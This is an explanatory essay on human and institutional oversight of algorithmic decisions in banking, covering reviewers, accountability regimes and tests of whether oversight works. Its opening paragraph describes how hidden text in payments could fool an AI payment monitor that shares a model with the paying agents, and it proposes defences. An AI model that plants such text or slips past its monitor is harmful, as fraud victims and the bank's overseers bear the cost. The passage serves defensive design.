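One harmful payment would still get past the monitor, and the reviewer might miss some of the other nine. The result could be much worse if the monitor and the agents share an underlying model, because hidden text that misleads one may mislead the other. The bank can reduce this risk by using a different model for the monitor and having it check payments against bank and supplier records instead of the agent's explanation. For some checks, such as whether an account number has changed, an ordinary comparison is cheaper and more reliable than AI. The bank should also let the monitor hold payments but never release them, so that a false alarm only delays a payment and any fraudulent payment the monitor misses still has to pass the fixed limits.

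## Who oversees the design, and how they can tell that oversight works

The laboratory's finance manager approves about five payments a day, but someone first had to decide which payments would wait for approval. If that person had forgotten to include payments with changed bank details, one could have gone to a fraudster's account without the manager seeing it. A bank's cut-offs, order limits and payment holds depend on similar choices. Firms therefore have to divide their money and attention between people who examine individual decisions and people who examine the rules behind them.

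### The case against relying on reviewers

Lawmakers have mostly relied on people to review individual decisions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". All 41 assume that a person can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green concludes from research in policing, the courts and other fields that people mostly cannot do this reliably.

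Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges erred in the other direction by often overriding recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

Part of the explanation is that organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. A review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and others, cited in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), fits this explanation. It found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance where the AI was better than the people and raised it where the AI was not. If a bank's model already predicts defaults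 better than its analysts, their review will therefore probably add little unless they have information the model doesn't use.

Green also objects that a review requirement makes bad systems look acceptable. Suppose a bank does not trust its model to refuse anyone without a clerk's confirmation. If the clerk cannot find the model's errors, the confirmation gives the bank no more reason to trust it. Green recommends improving the model or no longer using it. If the model ignores an important factor, its developers should add it instead of relying on a reviewer to remember it every time.

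Even a perfect reviewer cannot fix a system that has a bad purpose. If a lender built a model to find customers likely to run up penalty fees, a reviewer who corrected all its wrong predictions would only help the lender find more of them.

Green wants public agencies to publish a report before they use an algorithm for important decisions. The report would justify using the algorithm and show by experiment that people can supervise it. Developers would first test ordinary people in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then test the professionals who would do the job. The agency would also plan how to monitor its reviewers once the algorithm is in use. The public or a democratically accountable body would then approve or reject the report.

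Green wrote about governments but notes that much of the analysis applies elsewhere. A bank could write the justification and run the tests, but the public approval has no obvious equivalent because borrowers do not choose the bank's management.

Green divides the work between people and software by asking how much individual judgement a decision needs and how strongly rigorous tests support the algorithm. The table applies both questions to finance.

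| | Little judgement needed | Much judgement needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Algorithm has passed rigorous tests** | Mainly software: one small order within the pension fund's sale | Mainly people, with software if tests show that it helps them: a mortgage for parents on leave |
| **Algorithm has not** | Mainly people, with software if tests show that it helps them: a routine loan and an untested model | People alone: the courier's loan and a model trained on salaried employees |

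The same model can belong in different boxes for different applicants. A bank that tests its model only on all borrowers together might put the courier in the top left box, because the model works well for most of them.

### What a reviewer can prevent that a designer cannot

Green does not propose abolishing review. One good reason to keep it is individual justice, the idea that a decision should respond to a person's own circumstances and not only to those of similar people. Green cites the researcher Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual questions.

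Designers cannot do this alone, because nobody can list every unusual circumstance in advance. The bank that dealt with the man with the severance payment could add a field for such payments, which would help the next applicant like him, but someone had to notice his case first.

Customers also need a person who can consider new facts and change the decision. Green objects that a right to review after the decision puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. This is a strong argument against making appeals the main safeguard, but a weak one against offering them, because without appeals even a customer who knows exactly what went wrong has no one to report it to.

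The evidence on reviewers is also more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and in some of the lending experiments, reviewers with extra facts reduced defaults. Green says it is an open question how much review could improve. The disagreement is therefore largely about the burden of proof, because Green would presume that a review fails until a test shows that it works.

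In lending, design changes and reviews of individual decisions can each help applicants whom the other would miss. In a hypothetical example, a bank wrongly refuses 300 people a year, 240 because its software averages a year's income and 60 because of circumstances specific to each person. Reviewers who read every refusal and catch 30% of the mistakes would help 90 people. Changing the averaging rule could help all 240 without anyone having to spot the individual mistakes. It would not help the other 60, but reviewers would still catch 18 of those mistakes, so doing both could help 258 people.

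Oversight of trading depends even more on design, because only a limit set in advance can stop the first bad order. But order limits can't detect that a pension fund has phoned to say it no longer wants to sell. The trader who takes the call can stop the remaining orders, even though each is within its limits.

### Who oversees the system inside a firm

Financial firms traditionally divide this work into "three lines of defence". The business that uses a system owns its risks, independent risk and compliance staff challenge it, and internal auditors check both. The board and individual senior managers stand above all three. For the courier's bank, the division might look like this:

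| Who | What they do about the loan model | A question they should be able to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner, such as the head of lending | Chooses its purpose and cut-offs, watches the results, has faults repaired | Whom does it refuse, and why? |
| Independent risk and compliance staff | Test it, challenge it and can hold up its release | For whom is it unreliable? |
| Internal auditors | Check that the owner and the risk staff did their jobs | What happened to the last objection? |
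| Board | Decides how much risk to accept and whether to use such a model at all | What would make us switch it off? |
| Accountable senior manager | Answers to the regulator for this part of the bank | What did I do to find out? |

When several people share oversight of a model, each can assume that somebody else has dealt with a problem. In the earlier example, the bank's analysts knew that the model was unreliable for couriers, but the head of credit did not. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues, 2020) would address this by making a particular senior manager personally responsible for the AI in their area.

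Some argue that regulators cannot supervise AI well from outside, because they know less about a system than its developers do, its behaviour changes with its data, and it may interact with other systems in unexpected ways. A manager whose income and career depend on the system has a strong reason to find out how it works, and can set budgets, pay and risk limits for the people who build it.

Zetzsche and colleagues add two duties that the manager could not waive. Before the bank uses a system, the manager must carry out due diligence, including mapping its data and checking for gaps and poor quality. In the courier's case, this should reveal that the training data contain hardly any self-employed people. While the system is in use, the manager must be able to explain its functions, limits and risks. An independent committee can advise on difficult cases without taking over the responsibility.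 For example, Axon, which makes police body cameras, followed its ethics board's advice not to use facial recognition in them for the time being.

The manager also needs an off switch and a plan for working without the system, such as the manual trading and manual lending that Zetzsche and colleagues mention. The plan has to be realistic. The courier's bank, for example, could not handle all its lending manually because it has far too few analysts.

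Holding managers personally responsible can backfire. If the penalties are too harsh, careful people may refuse the job and leave it to reckless ones. Managers who answer only for their own areas may also watch their colleagues' areas less closely. Zetzsche and colleagues mention the Australian bank Westpac, where people were arguing about whom to blame for some 23 million alleged breaches of money-laundering rules. Reports attributed the breaches to a fairly obscure piece of software. As a compromise, Zetzsche and colleagues suggest giving the whole board some core duties and making individual managers responsible for the rest.

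A manager could also be blamed for a model that nobody could have understood. Zetzsche and colleagues want regulators to look at what the manager did, such as skipping due diligence. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, in force for banks since 2016, similarly asks whether a manager took "reasonable steps". A head of lending who asked where the model was weak, read the report and had the problem fixed should be safe from blame even if the model later fails in some other way, unlike one who never read the report.

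The European Banking Authority, which writes common rules and guidelines for banks in the EU, recently finalised guidelines on dividing such duties. According to A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026), each senior manager and head of a key function needs a written statement of their duties. The board must also approve a separate map of how these duties fit together, which the bank can use to look for gaps. Directors remain collectively responsible despite these individual statements. The guidelines are not legally binding, but banks must make every effort to comply.

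The National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026) reports that the British government plans to simplify its accountability regime for senior managers by reducing the number who need a regulator's approval in advance and removing the statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities. The regime remains in place after a review of AI in retail finance, but Mondaq's *Report Issued By The Mills Review* (2026) says the regulator is expected to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI.

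In October 2026 Britain's FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI. The FCA expects a firm to be able to say who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI in Financial Services* (2026). Some firms introduced AI tools before settling this, and when risks emerged, their staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports. One firm did better by asking an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

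### Checking the overseers

Senior people can approve a system with as little scrutiny as the clerk who clicks through a decision in eight seconds. A board that spends two hours a year on 40 AI systems has three minutes for each. The people who test, audit and approve systems can also be ignorant, tired or eager to please.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) assumes that overseers will fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Democracies make similar assumptions about politicians, and use elections, courts and the separation of powers to limit the damage. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from this tradition. They are meant mainly for public bodies, but most also suit a bank.

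The principle of justification, much like Green's proposal, requires evidence that overseers can do their job. Periodical mandates mean replacing outside auditors regularly, because an auditor who hopes for another contract may go easy on the client. The principle of limited competence stops any one institution from gaining too much power. Accountability lets people appeal against decisions and challenge the overseers. Transparency requires organisations to disclose how human oversight works and how well it performs.

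The remaining principle is collective decision-making. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. Two reviewers would disagree in 32% of cases and have no one to break the tie, so Laux recommends at least three people when the aim is better judgement. Two can still be enough when each has a veto. If both must approve a payment and each misses 20% of frauds, only 4% get past both. These figures are too optimistic for colleagues who share the same training and look at the same misleading screen.

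The principles can also conflict. Rotating auditors makes them less likely to be friends with the head of lending, but a new auditor may need a year to understand the model. Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum level of expertise.

Laux also notes that the person who sets a threshold influences every decision that follows. If a card company's developers lower the probability of fraud at which their software rejects a payment, more customers will have payments rejected. An auditor who looks only at the staff handling complaints would miss the developers, who made the most important choice.

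### Checks along the way

The EBA's head of digital finance, Ruta Merkeviciute, said in an interview reported in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* that people should check AI-based credit assessments, and not only at the end of a long process. Her colleague Alain Otaegui said that banks can already automate much of their identity and fraud checks, but should keep at least a minimal "human on the loop". In its autumn risk report, the EBA again said that the benefits of AI depend on sound governance and human oversight, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026).

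The position of a check matters because later steps can hide earlier mistakes. Suppose one AI system reads the courier's tax filing, a second sorts her account transactions, a third rates her and a fourth writes a summary for the analyst. If the first system treats her annual income as two years' income, the analyst receives a fluent summary that gives half her real income and shows no sign of the error.

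If each of the four steps goes wrong in 2% of cases, independently of the others, 7.8% of files will contain at least one error. A single check at the end that caught 30% of the faulty files would leave 5.4% of all files faulty. If reviewers checked every step against its source and caught 60% of the errors there, 3.2% would remain faulty, but this would take four times as many checks. These catch rates are invented. A bank could save time by checking a random sample at each step, which would reveal a repeated fault but miss most one-off errors.

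Banks may not have the staff for this. HSBC is looking into cutting about 20,000 jobs on the assumption that AI will let it shrink its middle and back offices, where the EBA is concerned about repetitive tasks. More checks are not necessarily better, either. If reviewers are as poor at finding errors as Green believes, a bank that adds four untested checks may mainly give them more chances to overturn correct results.

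### Why an override rate misleads

The easiest figure for a bank to report is how often its reviewers override the software, but this is very weak evidence of whether they help. The table compares four reviewers of a hypothetical model that makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong.

| Reviewer | Model's errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
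| Reverses nothing | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Reverses 50 decisions at random | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Reverses 50, half of them rightly | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Reverses 50, of which 40 rightly | 40 | 10 | 20 |

The reviewer who picks decisions at random will pick one of the model's errors only 5% of the time, so 50 reversals correct 2.5 errors on average and create 47.5 new ones, nearly doubling the total. The three reviewers who intervene all override 5% of decisions, which might look reassuring because it matches the model's error rate.

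Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the reversals are right. If one kind of error is more harmful than another, the bank should add up the harm instead of counting errors.

A rule that rewards frequent overrides can make oversight worse. Green points out that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. To avoid that classification, a manager could tell reviewers to disagree more, and they could comply by reversing decisions at random.

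### Better measures

To find out whether reviewers help, a bank has to know the right answer in at least some cases. It can plant test cases, as the Dutch data protection authority suggests. These should include correct outputs as well as wrong ones, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

Suppose the bank tests a reviewer by planting 60 wrong outputs and 60 correct ones that look unusual. The reviewer catches 45 of the wrong ones and overturns six of the correct ones, which gives 99 right answers out of 120, or 82.5%. The same reviewer could still add errors overall in real work, where the model is wrong only 5% of the time. At the same rates, over 1,000 real decisions, the reviewer would correct 37.5 of the model's 50 errors but introduce 95 new ones, leaving 107.5. The bank therefore has to apply the rate of caught errors and the rate of wrongly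 overturned decisions separately to its real mix of cases. It should also include some ordinary correct files in the test, because reviewers probably overturn those less often than unusual ones.

Testing a reviewer with only a few planted errors is unreliable. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors would catch all six in a six-error test about 12% of the time. If a reviewer catches 45 of 60 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 63% and 84%.

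The bank also has to choose errors that everyone would recognise, such as swapped files or an income recorded in cents. Laux warns that tests can create an illusion of certainty when people disagree about what a good outcome is. Two experienced analysts may reasonably disagree about whether to lend to the courier, so her file makes a poor test case. A reviewer who scores well on swapped files may still treat couriers unfairly.

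A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, called for such trials before anyone uses a high-risk system. It argued that nobody should use a system in its tested form if reviewers could not prevent its biases. The final Article 14 requires effective oversight but no such trial. A bank could run one by randomly assigning some decisions to human review and leaving the rest to the model. If review reduced errors from 5% to 4%, the bank would need about 6,700 decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would also need an independent way to establish which decisions were wrong, which is hard for refused loans.

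*Time per case* is easy to record, but the average can hide rushed reviews. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each of 80 files and 28 minutes on each of the other 20, the average is just under six minutes. The bank should look at the spread of times and at whether the reviewer opened the documents the decision depended on.

Appeals reveal mistakes that review missed, but only in the cases of people who complain. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, 200 of them appeal, and the lender reverses 60 of those refusals. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so the lender can't assume that 30% of all refusals were mistaken. It should also re-examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested. If 5% of the sample were mistaken, that would suggest about 490 mistaken refusals among the 9,800 people who didn't appeal, about eight times the number reversed on appeal.

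A low success rate on appeal may mean that the original decisions were sound or that the people hearing appeals are defending their colleagues. To find out which, a sample of the failed appeals should be re-examined by someone who did not work on the original decisions and does not report to the person responsible for them.

*Stop drills* provide similar evidence for trading systems. Suppose four drills take 2 minutes 40 seconds, 3 minutes 10 seconds, 2 minutes 55 seconds and 11 minutes 20 seconds. The average is about five minutes, but the firm should investigate the last drill. Perhaps the usual decision-maker was on holiday and the deputy did not know they were allowed to stop the system. The firm should also run false alarms to see whether staff stop healthy systems.

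*Near misses* are errors that a person or a system caught just in time. The Paypers reports that the FCA expects firms to include significant AI near misses in their incident reporting. These records show which control worked. If traders keep catching oversized baskets by eye, for example, the firm probably needs a lower hard limit.

The owner of a system should not grade the tests of its own oversight. Independent risk staff could choose the test cases and keep them secret, and auditors could check the scoring. Laux would also have technical standards under the AI Act require organisations to disclose how their overseers perform. Publishing the results would let outsiders compare banks. A bank could still improve its results by planting easy errors, so it would also have to describe the test.

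### When the reviewer is there to take the blame

Without such evidence, critics may suspect that a firm employs reviewers mainly for appearances. Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when a company mentions a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what that person does.

The company can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it. The police chief also blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective faced disciplinary action. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective, because the chief had chosen to use such a system and the companies had chosen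 to supply it.

Organisations can use this arrangement to claim credit as well as avoid blame. According to Green, Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits. A lender could similarly tell investors that its model outperforms loan officers while telling regulators that loan officers correct the model.

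The suspicion is sometimes unfair. Some reviewers prevent harm, and a careless reviewer may deserve part of the blame. Financial regulators may also reject the excuse. After the trader's mistake at Citigroup, British regulators fined the company for its weak controls.

General statements that people are involved in decisions do not show whether their oversight works. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. That figure does not measure how often those people changed anything, or whether their changes were right.

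Wilson and colleagues suggest asking who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any meaningful effect. A bank could answer the last question by comparing its reviewers' decisions with the decisions the model would have made alone. If the reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, and the bank recorded this before anyone complained, it has good evidence that its oversight works. If they make no difference, the bank may still want them to explain decisions and listen to customers, but it should stop describing them as a safeguard against the model's errors.

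The bank's response to a failed test is also evidence. Suppose the eight-second clerk misses a planted error because the screen shows too little. If the bank warns the clerk but leaves the screen and the daily target unchanged, the critics are probably right about why the clerk is there. If the head of lending has to add the applicant's file, allow time to read it and repeat the test, the bank is treating the failure as a fault in its own design.
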